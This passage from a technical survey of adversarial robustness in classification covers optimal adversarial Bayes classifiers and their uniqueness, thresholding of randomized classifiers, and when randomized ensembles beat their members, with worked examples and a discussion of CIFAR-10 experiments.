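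This set is optimal against an attacker who ignores sets of ν-measure zero, but it may still contain stray points that a real attacker could use. The last step removes them. It relabels the entire ε-ball around a point in the support of the data as 1 if almost all of the ball lies in A, and as 2 if almost all of it lies outside A. These changes affect only a set of ν-measure zero, and afterwards the supremum and the essential supremum agree at every point in the support.

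The two instructions cannot conflict when the balls are open. If a ball to be relabelled 1 met a ball to be relabelled 2, their intersection would contain a small ball of positive ν-measure, almost all of which would have to lie both inside and outside A. Closed balls allow a conflict because they can meet at a single point of ν-measure zero. In the earlier example with data at 0 and 2 and ε = 1, the point 1 would need both labels.

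The proof therefore gives an optimal Borel classifier for every ε in the open-ball model. Using a minimizer from the closed-ball model would work only where the two optima agree, so it could fail for countably many values of ε.

### The shape of the minimizers

If A and B are both optimal, so are A ∪ B and A ∩ B, because by submodularity their risks add up to at most twice the minimum. Bungert and colleagues use this to show that there is a largest and a smallest optimal set, up to sets of ν-measure zero.

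A minimizer A can be used to construct many others. Expanding A and then contracting the result fills narrow gaps and gives a set C that contains A and has the same expansion. Contracting A and then expanding the result removes thin protrusions and gives a set O that lies inside A and has the same contraction. Any set B between O and C therefore has an expansion no larger than A's and a contraction no smaller, so its risk is no higher.

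Awasthi and colleagues use these operations to find an optimal set A in which every point belongs to some closed ε-ball contained in A. They call this property pseudo-certifiable robustness, and they find another optimal set whose complement has the property. The ball need not be centered at the point. If it had to be, no point within ε of the decision boundary could have the property.

In Euclidean space with the usual distance, Bungert and colleagues fit a smooth surface between O and C. The boundary of the resulting minimizer is locally the graph of a differentiable function whose slope changes by at most a constant times s^(1/3) between points a distance s apart. Such a minimizer exists for every ε > 0, even when the data set is finite or the ordinary Bayes classifier has a ragged boundary.

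This regularity has limits. If four equal masses sit at the corners (±ε, ±ε) of a square, with the same class at opposite corners, a classifier with zero risk must give each open ball of radius ε around a corner the label of that corner. Any boundary must then pass through the small gap between the four balls, so no minimizer has touching balls of radius ε on both sides of its boundary everywhere. The best possible radius is (√2 − 1)ε, or about 0.41ε.

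### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

Without an attacker, two optimal classifiers count as the same if they disagree only on a set of probability zero, but this criterion fails under attack. If the data have a density, a countable dense set of points has probability zero, yet every ball contains some of these points. If they are relabelled, the attacker can therefore move any input to a relabelled point.

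Frank instead compares minimizers by equivalence up to degeneracy, the relation from the two-point example. Two minimizers are equivalent if every Borel set between them is also optimal, and the minimizer is unique up to degeneracy if all minimizers are equivalent. When the data have a density, this relation is an equivalence relation, and uniqueness holds exactly when P₂(A^ε) is the same for every optimal A. In that case, all optimal classifiers split their adversarial errors between the classes in the same way. Frank also gives an example without a density in which the relation is not an equivalence relation.

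The striped sets are all equivalent, and for that distribution the minimizer is unique up to degeneracy. The equivalent classifiers can still differ in ordinary risk. Always answering 1 gives an ordinary risk of 0.1, but labelling all of [−⅛, ⅛] as 2 reduces it to 0.05 at no cost in adversarial risk. For ε between ⅛ and ¼, the largest such saving is (1 − 4ε)/10. (Frank gives 2(1 − 4ε)/5, which at ε = ⅛ would exceed the total probability of class 2.)

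Uniqueness can also fail completely. Let both classes have probability ½ and the same uniform distribution on a closed ball of radius ε. The center of the ball is within ε of every data point. Whichever label a deterministic classifier gives the center, the attacker can move all data from the other class there, so the adversarial risk is at least ½. "Always 1" and "always 2" both attain this bound, but they are not equivalent. A classifier that splits the ball by a plane through the center lies between them and has adversarial risk 1, because the attacker can push almost every data point across the plane.

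Uniqueness matters in practice for surrogate losses, which training algorithms minimize in place of the zero-one loss. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, for data with a density, minimizing a standard convex surrogate always leads to the optimal adversarial risk if and only if the classifier that minimizes adversarial risk is unique up to degeneracy.

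### Boundary points in one dimension

On the line, if both classes have densities, Frank proves that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to a union of intervals in which all lengths and gaps exceed 2ε. An interval of length 2ε or less contains at most one ball of radius ε. If A contains such an interval as a separate piece, almost no class 1 data in it are safe from attack, so deleting it does not increase the adversarial risk. By the same argument, neither does filling a short gap. The corresponding statement is false in higher dimensions, and Frank cites an example by Bungert and colleagues in which no adversarial Bayes classifier has touching balls on both sides.

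The spacing makes it possible to find each boundary point separately. Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of P₁ and P₂, and suppose that the label changes from 2 to 1 at a. The attacker defeats class 2 data to the right of a − ε and class 1 data to the left of a + ε. Moving a slightly to the right changes the risk at the rate p₁(a + ε) − p₂(a − ε), so where the densities are continuous, an optimal a satisfies

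p₁(a + ε) = p₂(a − ε).

At ε = 0 this becomes the usual condition that the two densities are equal at the boundary. If the predicted class changes from 1 to 2 at b, the condition is p₂(b + ε) = p₁(b − ε). To find all minimizers up to equivalence, one solves these equations, forms every union of intervals with the required spacing, and compares the risks.

For two Gaussian classes with equal weights and variances, the only candidates are the threshold halfway between the means and the two constant classifiers. The threshold is optimal when ε is at most half the distance between the means, and both constant classifiers are optimal when ε is larger. With means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the threshold has ordinary risk 0.16. Its adversarial risk is 0.31 at ε = 0.5 and 0.5 at ε = 1, where it equals the risk of the constant classifiers. The minimizer is therefore unique up to degeneracy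 only for ε < 1.

In another of Frank's examples, the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and the probability of class 1 is ¼ to the left of 0 and ¾ to the right. The ordinary Bayes classifier is unique, but for ε up to ⅓ every threshold between −ε and ε has optimal adversarial risk. A threshold at y has ordinary risk 0.25 + |y|/4, so at ε = 0.2 the error rates of these thresholds on clean data range from 25% to 30%. Someone who wants accuracy as well as robustness would choose the threshold at 0.

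If the data fill an interval and neither class is certain at any point in it, increasing the budget ε cannot increase the number of separate regions that the classifier assigns to either label. Frank also proves a result for data that are uniform on an interval, with a continuous class probability that equals ½ at finitely many points. Every minimizer is then equivalent to one whose boundary points each lie within ε of one of those points.

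### How much the attacker costs the best classifier

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Morris and Murray, 2026) proves that, in higher dimensions and under suitable regularity conditions, the optimal adversarial decision regions converge to the ordinary Bayes region as ε tends to 0. The convergence is in Hausdorff distance on bounded regions, so every point of one decision region lies close to the other when ε is small enough.

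*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* bounds how far a classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary Bayes risk. Let S be the classifier's ordinary excess risk plus the probability that an input lies within ε of a point with a different predicted label. For every classifier and distribution, the difference is at least S/2 and at most S. Unlike the perimeter term of Bungert and colleagues, the probability in S includes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. For a given classifier, this probability depends only on the distribution of the inputs, not on their labels.

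Suppose that the class probability η crosses ½ within an interval of width h and moves away from ½ by about h^β on either side, where the exponent β describes how smooth η is. A classifier that ignores the crossing loses ordinary accuracy of order h^(β+1), while one that follows it adds a boundary, which increases the adversarial risk by order ε. This detail of the Bayes boundary is therefore worth keeping only if h is larger than roughly ε^(1/(β+1)).

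The theorem that results covers inputs in a unit cube with a density bounded above and away from 0. It assumes that η lies within t of ½ with probability at most a constant times t^α. Subject to some restrictions on α and β, the best classifier's adversarial risk can then exceed the ordinary Bayes risk by an amount of order

ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1, and ε if αβ > 1,

and by no more than that order. A logarithmic factor can appear when αβ = 1. If η is smoother in some directions than in others, β refers to the least smooth one. With β = 1 and α = ½, the exponent is ¾, so reducing ε by a factor of 16 reduces this worst-case cost only by a factor of 8.

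A classifier learned from n examples has an additional error of order n^(−b(1+α)/(2b+d)), where d is the number of dimensions and b is the harmonic mean of the smoothness exponents in the different directions. No learning method can improve on the sum of the two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case. More examples reduce only the statistical term, since the attack term remains even when the distribution is known. These rates are measured against the ordinary Bayes risk, so once the attack term dominates, they no longer show how quickly a learned classifier approaches the lowest adversarial risk.

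Requiring accuracy on clean data can also slow down learning to be robust. For d = 1, β = 1, α = ½ and ε = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess is of order n^(−3/8). If the method must also attain the best rate for ordinary risk, the adversarial excess rises to order n^(−1/3). The ratio of these two rates is n^(1/24), which grows without bound but is only about 1.8 for a million examples. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* also describes a more favourable result by Lange and Vasilyan (2025), who compare against the best linear classifier and assume well-behaved, bell-shaped input distributions. For any target accuracy δ, their algorithm keeps the ordinary risk within order δ of the best linear classifier's, and the probability that an input falls near the decision boundary within order ε + δ.

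## Replacing a randomized two-class classifier by a threshold

With two classes, a randomized classifier can be turned into a deterministic one that is at least as robust. One function h describes a randomized two-class classifier, where h(x) is the probability that it answers 1 at x. For a threshold α between 0 and 1, let A_α be the set of points where h(x) > α. The threshold rule for α answers 1 on A_α and 2 everywhere else. In 2023, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that

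R_ε(h) ≥ ∫₀¹ R_ε(A_α) dα ≥ inf over α of R_ε(A_α).

The adversarial risk of h is therefore at least the average risk of its threshold rules, so some threshold rule does at least as well as h. Since this holds for every h, the randomization gap is zero with two classes.

### The proof

If α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the threshold rule outputs 1 at any fixed point x with probability h(x), just as h does. But an attacker facing a threshold rule can choose x′ knowing α, while an attacker facing h has to choose x′ before the draw. The proof shows that knowing α does not help the attacker.

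For a class 2 data point x, let s be the supremum of h over the ball B_ε(x). The attacker defeats h at x with probability s. The attacker defeats the threshold rule at x exactly when h exceeds α somewhere in the ball, that is, when α < s. The attacker therefore defeats a fraction s of the threshold rules.

For a class 1 data point, let i be the infimum of h over the ball. The loss of h is 1 − i. The attacker now needs a point where h is at most α. Such a point exists if α > i and does not exist if α < i, so the attacker defeats a fraction 1 − i of the rules. For both classes, the average loss of the threshold rules equals the loss of h. Averaging over the data and exchanging the order of the two averages proves the theorem.

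The argument works because the attacker's aim does not depend on α. The attacker always wants h as high as possible for a class 2 point and as low as possible for a class 1 point.

This proof gives equality for every Borel function h. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues claim it only for h that are continuous or take finitely many values, because in their lemma they compare the attacks at each α separately. At α = i, the attacker succeeds only if h reaches its infimum in the ball, but a single value of α does not change the integral. García Trillos and colleagues state the equality without the extra condition.

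An exceptional threshold can still be much better than the rest. Suppose all the data lie at 0 and belong to class 1, and let ε = 1, h(0) = 1 and h(x) = min(|x|, 1) elsewhere. The attacker can make h arbitrarily small by moving the data slightly away from 0, so h has adversarial risk 1, as does every threshold rule with α > 0. But the rule with α = 0 answers 1 everywhere and has risk 0.

### An example with two threshold rules

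Let ε = 0.5. Class 2 has mass 0.5 at −1.2, and class 1 has mass 0.2 at 0 and 0.3 at 2. The randomized classifier h never predicts class 1 below −1, predicts it with probability ½ on [−1, 1], and always predicts it above 1.

The attacker can move the class 2 data to −1, where h errs half the time. The class 1 data at 0 cannot leave the interval where h is ½, and the data at 2 cannot leave the region where h is 1. The adversarial risk of h is therefore 0.5 × ½ + 0.2 × ½ = 0.35.

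Apart from α = 1, which always gives the answer 2, there are only two threshold rules. The table gives their worst-case loss at each data point.

| Classifier | Loss at −1.2 | Loss at 0 | Loss at 2 | Adversarial risk | Ordinary risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized classifier h | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 1 from −1 upward (α < ½) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 above 1 (½ ≤ α < 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

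Each rule covers half of the thresholds, and the average of 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.35, as the theorem requires. The second rule is more robust than h.

It also makes twice as many errors on clean data. No threshold rule in this example is at least as good as h on both measures, so replacing h may mean giving up some ordinary accuracy. But the ordinary risk of h is also the average of the threshold rules' ordinary risks, so for any fixed weighted sum of the two risks, some threshold rule does at least as well as h.

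The best threshold rule is not always the best deterministic classifier. A threshold rule can change its answer only where h changes value, here at −1 or 1. A classifier that switches from 2 to 1 at −0.6 has adversarial risk 0, because the adversary can move class 2 data only as far right as −0.7 and class 1 data only as far left as −0.5.

### Thresholds of an optimal classifier

If h is optimal among randomized classifiers, none of its threshold rules can have a lower risk. Their average risk equals that of h, so the set of thresholds that give a higher risk must have length zero. García Trillos and colleagues conclude that almost every threshold gives an optimal deterministic classifier. They obtain their deterministic Borel minimizer by first proving that an optimal randomized classifier exists and then thresholding it. The threshold theorem alone would show only that the infimum of the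 risk is the same over deterministic and randomized classifiers.

For example, a fair coin is an optimal classifier in the earlier case of two classes spread uniformly over the same ball. Thresholding it at α gives the constant classifier "always 1" for α < ½ and "always 2" for α ≥ ½, both of which are also optimal.

The threshold rule may not be optimal at a few thresholds. In the earlier example with masses 0.6 and 0.4, always answering 1 is optimal, with risk 0.4. This classifier has h = 1 everywhere, so the threshold rule also always answers 1 at every threshold except α = 1, where it always answers 2 and has risk 0.6.

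Bungert and colleagues had already used a version of this identity in their existence proof for open balls. Their version is a coarea formula, in which the perimeter term of h equals the average of the perimeter terms of its level sets. One can therefore solve their convex problem over functions and then threshold the solution.

### Randomized ensembles and weighted votes

For each input, a randomized ensemble draws one of M deterministic classifiers f₁, …, f_M with probabilities p₁, …, p_M and outputs that classifier's label. With two classes, h(x) is the total probability of the classifiers that output 1 at x. The threshold rule outputs 1 when this total exceeds α, so it is a weighted vote. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that boosting, a method that trains simple classifiers in sequence and combines their votes, can learn classifiers of this form.

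A sum of some of the weights can take at most 2^M values, so the average over thresholds becomes a finite sum. If r₁ < … < r_n are the values, with r₁ = 0 and r_n = 1, then

R_ε(h) = (r₂ − r₁) R_ε(A_{r₁}) + … + (r_n − r_{n−1}) R_ε(A_{r_{n−1}}).

Ten classifiers with unequal weights can give up to 1,023 different votes, not counting α = 1. With equal weights there are only ten. The first outputs 1 when at least one classifier does, the second when at least two do, and so on up to all ten. The equally weighted ensemble's adversarial risk equals the average of the adversarial risks of these ten votes.

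The earlier coin-flip mixture of f₁ and f₂ had adversarial risk ¾, although each classifier alone had risk 1. Thresholding the mixture gives two deterministic classifiers. The first answers +1 if at least one of f₁ and f₂ does, and has risk 1. The second answers +1 only if both do. Since f₁ and f₂ answer +1 in separate regions, it always answers −1, and it has risk ½. The average of the two risks is ¾, the same as the mixture's risk. The second classifier does better than the mixture but is neither f₁ nor f₂, so the theorem is consistent with a mixture beating every member of its base family.

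Taking a vote requires evaluating every classifier on each input, while the randomized ensemble evaluates only one. But the vote always gives the same answer for the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting that input repeatedly.

Some families of classifiers already contain every weighted vote of their members. A weighted vote answers 1 wherever some group of classifiers with enough total weight all answer 1, so its class 1 region is a union of intersections of the classifiers' class 1 regions. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use this to prove that randomized ensembles cannot lower the minimum risk if the family's class 1 regions are closed under unions and intersections. This condition holds for the rules "answer 1 to the right of t" on a line, but not for half-planes, since two half-planes can intersect in a wedge.

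### Input noise and smoothing

Another common defence adds random noise η to the input before passing it to a fixed classifier f. The probability of answering 1 is then

h(x) = P( f(x + η) = 1 ),

and the threshold rule answers 1 when this probability exceeds α. At α = ½, this is randomized smoothing, which reports the label that f gives most often under noise. Despite its name, a smoothed classifier is deterministic if it uses the exact probabilities. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that for every two-class classifier with input noise, smoothing with a suitable threshold is at least as robust.

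In the earlier Gaussian example, the means are −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 1 and ε = 0.5. Suppose f outputs 1 to the right of 0 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The noisy classifier then has adversarial risk 0.36. Smoothing at α = ½ puts the boundary back at 0 and reduces the risk to 0.31, which is optimal for these data. Raising α to 0.84 would move the boundary to about 1.

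With the usual choice α = ½, the smoothed classifier can have a higher risk than the noisy one. If h is 0.49 throughout the ball around every data point and all the data belong to class 1, the noisy classifier has risk 0.51, while the smoothed classifier predicts class 2 and has risk 1. Its risk is always at most twice that of h, because h errs at least half the time at any point where the smoothed classifier errs. To guarantee a risk no higher than that of h, one has to choose α using the data distribution and the budget.

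The exact probability is often impractical to compute for a neural network. *EvA* (2025), which uses smoothing in robustness certificates, notes that many schemes instead need a large number of random samples. If the classifier draws new samples for every input, its answer is random again.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, remove this randomness by drawing t samples in advance and always taking the majority vote over them. Their theorem assumes that the attacker can choose among only finitely many points for each input. If there are N such points, it uses t = (100/γ²) log(N/δ) samples, where γ is a margin below ½. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fixed vote then has adversarial risk at most

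δ + 2R/(1 − 2γ),

where R is the risk of the original randomized classifier. For R = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 + δ. This is weaker than the guarantee for the best threshold, mainly because the vote always uses ½. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula asks for about 115,000 samples.

Far fewer classifiers were enough in an experiment on CIFAR-10 by Ahmadi and colleagues, which used networks with random filters in the first layer. A vote of 11 networks with fixed filters had 63.0% accuracy under a standard gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters in one network. The comparison does not isolate the effect of fixing the randomness, because each of the 11 networks was trained with its own filters. The fixed vote had higher accuracy, 67.0%, under AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that is usually stronger than the gradient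 attack. AutoAttack must therefore have missed some successful perturbations, and the vote's true adversarial accuracy is at most 63.0%.

### Where the proof uses two classes

With two classes, h is the probability of label 1 and 1 − h is the probability of label 2. A threshold α assigns label 1 where h > α and label 2 everywhere else, which is where 1 − h ≥ 1 − α. Every point therefore gets exactly one label, and each label's region is a level set of that label's probability.

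With three classes, averaging over thresholds still works separately for the level sets of each label probability h_k. García Trillos and colleagues likewise write the multiclass adversarial risk as the ordinary risk plus one variation term for each class. But the level sets of different classes need not give each point exactly one label. If the label probabilities at a point are (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), a common threshold of 0.4 selects both label 1 and label 2, while a threshold of 0.5 selects none.

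We can make the regions fit together by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into consecutive pieces of lengths h₁(x), h₂(x) and h₃(x), drawing one number U for all inputs, and reporting the label whose piece contains U. Each value of U gives a deterministic classifier, and averaging over U recovers h at every point. Under attack, however, the average loss of these classifiers can differ from the loss of h. Suppose that an attacker can move a class 2 data point to a point with probabilities (½, ½, 0) or to a second point with probabilities (0, ½, ½), and that h₂ is ½ throughout the data point's ball. The loss of h is ½. If U is below ½, the first point gets label 1, and if U is above ½, the second gets label 3. An attacker who knows U therefore always succeeds, so the average loss of the deterministic classifiers is 1.

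With two classes, one piece always starts at 0 and the other always ends at 1, so neither can shift without changing length. A third class adds a middle piece that can, so the best attack may depend on U. No other construction can extend the theorem to all three-class problems, because García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim give a three-class example in which a randomized classifier has lower adversarial risk than every deterministic one.

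A weaker guarantee holds for any number of classes. A classifier that always reports the most probable label under h has adversarial risk at most twice that of h, because it can be wrong only where h assigns the correct label probability at most ½.

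## When randomization helps within a limited family of classifiers

With two classes, the threshold theorem makes randomness unnecessary only if the defender can use the threshold rules. In practice the defender chooses from a limited base family, such as linear rules or neural networks of a fixed size, which may not include the threshold rules. A mixture can then have a lower adversarial risk than every member of the family. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues derived a formula for exactly when this happens, and it holds for any number of classes.

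### The matching penny gap

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choices are predictable can lose every round, but would win half of them on average by tossing the coin, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, and at some data point the attacker can fool either one, but no single perturbation fools both. Either classifier is certain to fail there if used alone. If the defender picks one by a fair coin toss, the attacker has to guess which, and the expected loss at that point falls to ½.

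Now let a mixture use the classifiers f₁, …, f_M with probabilities p₁, …, p_M. At a data point (x, y), let V(x, y) be the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool when each may get its own perturbation. Let S(x, y) be the largest total probability that the attacker can fool with one perturbation. The matching penny gap is

π(x, y) = V(x, y) − S(x, y).

It is never negative, and it gives the mixture's advantage over its members:

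R_ε(h) = p₁R_ε(f₁) + … + p_M R_ε(f_M) − E[π(x, y)].

This holds because f_m has worst-case loss 1 at (x, y) if the attacker can fool it and 0 otherwise, so the members' average worst-case loss there is V(x, y). The mixture's loss at a point x′ is the total probability of the members that are wrong at x′, and the largest value of this loss over the ball is S(x, y). Averaging V over the data gives the members' average risk, and averaging S gives the mixture's risk, so the expected gap is the difference between the two risks. The same proof covers infinite families, such as a network with random noise in its weights.

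In the earlier coin-flip example on a line, f₁ and f₂ both have adversarial risk 1. Half of the data are at 0 and have a gap of ½, and the rest have a gap of 0. The formula gives 1 − ¼ = ¾, as before.

A positive gap makes the mixture better than the average of its members, but the defender could simply use the best member of the family. Let R* be the lowest adversarial risk in the base family, or the infimum if no member attains it. Subtracting R* from both sides of the formula shows that the mixture's risk is below R* if and only if

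E[π(x, y)] > p₁(R_ε(f₁) − R*) + … + p_M(R_ε(f_M) − R*).

For randomization to help, the expected gap must exceed the members' average excess risk. If two different members both attain R*, any positive expected gap is enough. If one attains R* and the other's risk is higher by δ, an equal mixture needs an expected gap above δ/2.

### Two half-planes

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate the condition with four data points in the plane and ε = 1. The point (0, 1) has class 1 and probability ½. The points (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2) have class 2 and probability ⅙ each. The base family is the set of linear classifiers, which assign class 1 to one side of a straight line and class 2 to the other.

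Every linear rule has adversarial risk at least ⅓. A rule that the attacker can fool at (0, 1) has risk at least ½. A rule that is safe there can protect at most one of the other three points. It cannot protect both upper points of class 2, because (0, 1) lies only 0.1 below their midpoint and a straight line cannot pass far enough from all three of these points.

Protecting (0, −2) and one upper point is also impossible. Write the rule as "answer 1 where w₁u + w₂v + b > 0" at the point (u, v), with w₁² + w₂² = 1. A data point is safe if it lies on the correct side, more than a distance 1 from the line. For (0, 1), (0, −2) and (−2.7, 1.1), this means

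w₂ + b > 1,  2w₂ − b > 1,  2.7w₁ − 1.1w₂ − b > 1.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₂ > ⅔. Adding the first and third gives 2.7w₁ − 0.1w₂ > 2, so w₁ > 0.76. Then w₁² + w₂² exceeds 1, which is a contradiction. The case of the other upper point follows by symmetry.

Two rules, f₁ and f₂, attain a risk of ⅓. f₁ assigns class 1 where 0.825u + 0.565v + 0.537 > 0, and f₂ is its reflection in the vertical axis. Each protects (0, 1) and one upper class 2 point. The attacker can move (0, −2) far enough to fool either rule, but not both at once, because the region where both assign class 1 is a wedge whose tip, (0, −0.95), is just out of reach. The bottom point therefore has a gap of ½, the expected gap is 1/12, and an equal mixture of the two rules has risk ⅓ − 1/12 = ¼.

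The mixture has two threshold rules, which answer 1 on the union and on the intersection of the two half-planes. By the threshold theorem, their risks average ¼, so at least one of them has risk at most ¼. That rule's risk is then at most ⅙, because a deterministic classifier's risk on these data is always a multiple of ⅙. The worst-case losses at each point show that the intersection rule has risk 0.

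| Classifier | (0, 1) | (−2.7, 1.1) | (2.7, 1.1) | (0, −2) | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Equal mixture | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| 1 if either rule answers 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 if both rules answer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wedge classifies every point correctly under every attack, but it isn't a linear rule. Randomization helps here only because the defender is restricted to linear rules.

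### How much a mixture can gain

With two classifiers, the formula also determines the best probabilities. Let m be the probability of the data points at which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. The gap at these points is the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose that f₁ has risk R₁, f₂ has risk R₂ ≥ R₁, and the mixture uses f₂ with probability p ≤ ½. Its risk is then

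R₁ + p(R₂ − R₁ − m).

If m is greater than R₂ − R₁, the risk falls as p increases to ½, then rises as the gap shrinks again. The best mixture therefore uses equal probabilities and has risk (R₁ + R₂ − m)/2. If m is no greater than R₂ − R₁, using f₁ alone is at least as good as any mixture. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proves this result and a similar one for three classifiers, where at least one of ten candidates is always optimal: the single classifiers, the equal mixtures of two or three, and the mixtures with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ in some order.

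The attacker can fool f₁ at every data point counted in m, so m is at most R₁. The equal mixture's risk is therefore at least R₂/2, and mixing two equally robust classifiers can at best halve their risk. For M classifiers with risks R₁ ≤ … ≤ R_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that no mixture has a risk below the smallest of

R₁, R₂/2, R₃/3, …, R_M/M.

When every member has risk r, the lower limit on the mixture's risk is r/M. A mixture reaches it only if, with probability 1 over the data, no single perturbation fools two members. A mixture is never worse than its worst member, but a vote can be. For example, the union of the two half-planes has risk ½, although each rule has risk ⅓.

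An infinite family has no such lower limit, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which mixing reduces the risk from 1 to 0. All the data lie at the origin and belong to class 1. Each rule in the family assigns class 1 to points on the origin's side of a line at distance ε from the origin, and class 2 to points on the line or beyond it. The attacker can fool any one rule, but only by moving the data to the point where that rule's line touches the ball of radius ε around the origin. No two rules share this point, so if the defender draws the line's direction uniformly at random, each perturbation fools the chosen rule with probability 0.

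The size of this gain depends on the exact budget. With any smaller budget, every rule in the family would already have risk 0. With a budget 1% larger, the attacker could reach slightly beyond the lines, and one perturbation in the plane would fool about 4.5% of the rules. The gain also depends on the family's strange omission of the constant classifier that always outputs 1, which has risk 0 at every budget.

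### Families in which mixing gains nothing

Let A and B be the class 1 regions of two classifiers. Their equal mixture has risk (R_ε(A) + R_ε(B) − m)/2, and by the threshold theorem this is also the average risk of the two votes. Hence

R_ε(A ∪ B) + R_ε(A ∩ B) = R_ε(A) + R_ε(B) − m.

The submodularity used by Bungert and colleagues implies that the left side is at most R_ε(A) + R_ε(B), and the difference is exactly the probability m. In the linear example, the equation becomes ½ + 0 = ⅓ + ⅓ − ⅙.

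If the family contains both A ∪ B and A ∩ B, one of them is at least as robust as the equal mixture of A and B. This is the simplest case of the earlier theorem that mixing does not improve robustness in a family closed under unions and intersections.

The equation also restricts the optimal members of a closed family. If A and B both attain the lowest risk R*, the right side is 2R* − m and the left side is at least 2R*, so m must be 0. Two optimal classifiers can still fail on different data points, but at almost every point where the attacker can fool each of them separately, it can also fool both at once.

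In some families the gap is zero for every mixture, whether or not its members are optimal. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct one such family, with parallel boundaries, by expanding a fixed region by different distances. Each classifier predicts class 1 inside its expanded region. Of any two such regions, one contains the other. A perturbation that moves a class 2 point into the smaller region also moves it into the larger one, and a perturbation that moves a class 1 point out of the larger region also moves it out of the smaller one. So if the attacker can fool each classifier separately, a single perturbation can fool both.

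Closure is hard to satisfy for a family of classifiers trained in practice. A vote among several networks of a fixed size is a larger network, which may be outside the original family. A randomized ensemble avoids the extra computation of a vote, so it could still be useful if its members had a large enough gap.

### Experiments with randomized ensembles

Pinot and colleagues built such an ensemble from two networks. They trained the first on attacked versions of its examples, a standard defence called adversarial training. They then trained the second in the ordinary way on images attacked to fool the first. Their motivation was a theorem that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better against an attacker who is penalized for moving points.

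The ensemble used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported that its accuracy was 0.55 under a gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 0.80 instead of 0.83.

The limits on two-member mixtures suggest that the figure of 0.55 is too high. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the second network in this design has adversarial risk 1, so the attacker can fool it on every image. The mixture is then right with probability 0.8 on images where the first network withstands every attack, and with probability at most 0.2 elsewhere. If the first network is no more robust than the single network in the comparison, the mixture's accuracy is at most

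0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.452.

For two classifiers, the best choice is an equal mixture or a single classifier, and an unequal mixture can at most tie with it. If a search finds that probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 do better than both of these options, its attack is probably missing successful perturbations.

Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), identified the weakness in the attack used by Pinot and colleagues, who had adapted the usual gradient attack to increase the average loss of the two networks. This loss is a smooth substitute for the zero-one loss, and the perturbation that increases it most may lie between the directions that would fool each classifier.

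The linear example has this problem at (0, −2). With equal probabilities and the usual cross-entropy loss, the horizontal parts of the gradients of f₁ and f₂ cancel, so the attack moves the point straight up to (0, −1). The average cross-entropy loss is at its maximum there, but both rules still classify the point correctly. Moving the point diagonally toward either line would make one rule misclassify it, so the true expected loss is ½. The gradient attack finds no error, and more gradient steps would not help.

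Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that considers the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. It approximates each classifier by a linear one near the current point, steps toward the nearest boundary, and keeps the step only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They used it on ensembles trained by the method of Pinot and colleagues, with several network designs and four image datasets. In every comparison, the ensemble was less robust than a single adversarially trained network, and the best policy was to use the first network all the time.

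Another experiment used an equal mixture of three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. The new attack found perturbations that fooled the mixture far more often than the gradient attack did, even though attacks on one network rarely fooled the others. Low transfer between networks is weak evidence for a large matching penny gap, because an attack aimed at one network isn't designed to fool the rest. The gap is large only if no perturbation in the ball fools many of the networks together.

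In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag used the theory to train better ensembles. They start with an adversarially trained network. Each further network begins as a copy of the previous one and is trained on attacks against the whole current mixture, including itself. This keeps every member reasonably robust, so the average excess risk stays small. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixtures of four or five such networks were about three to five percentage points more accurate than a single adversarially trained network under Dbouk and Shanbhag's own stronger attack.

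Much of this gain came without any special effort to make the networks different. Dbouk and Shanbhag also adversarially trained networks separately, from different random starting points, and mixtures of these networks still beat the single network in every test. Such networks have similar risks, so even a modest gap is enough for mixing to help. On CIFAR-10, deterministic ensembles that combined the outputs of four networks were about as robust as the specially trained mixtures but needed four times as much computation per image, so the practical benefit of randomization was the saving in computation. All of these accuracies are upper bounds, since a better attack could reduce them.

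In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed another training method, which adjusts the networks and their probabilities together. They proved that an idealized, continuous-time version of it converges to an equilibrium between randomized players, but the proof doesn't cover the finite mixture of networks that the algorithm trains in practice.

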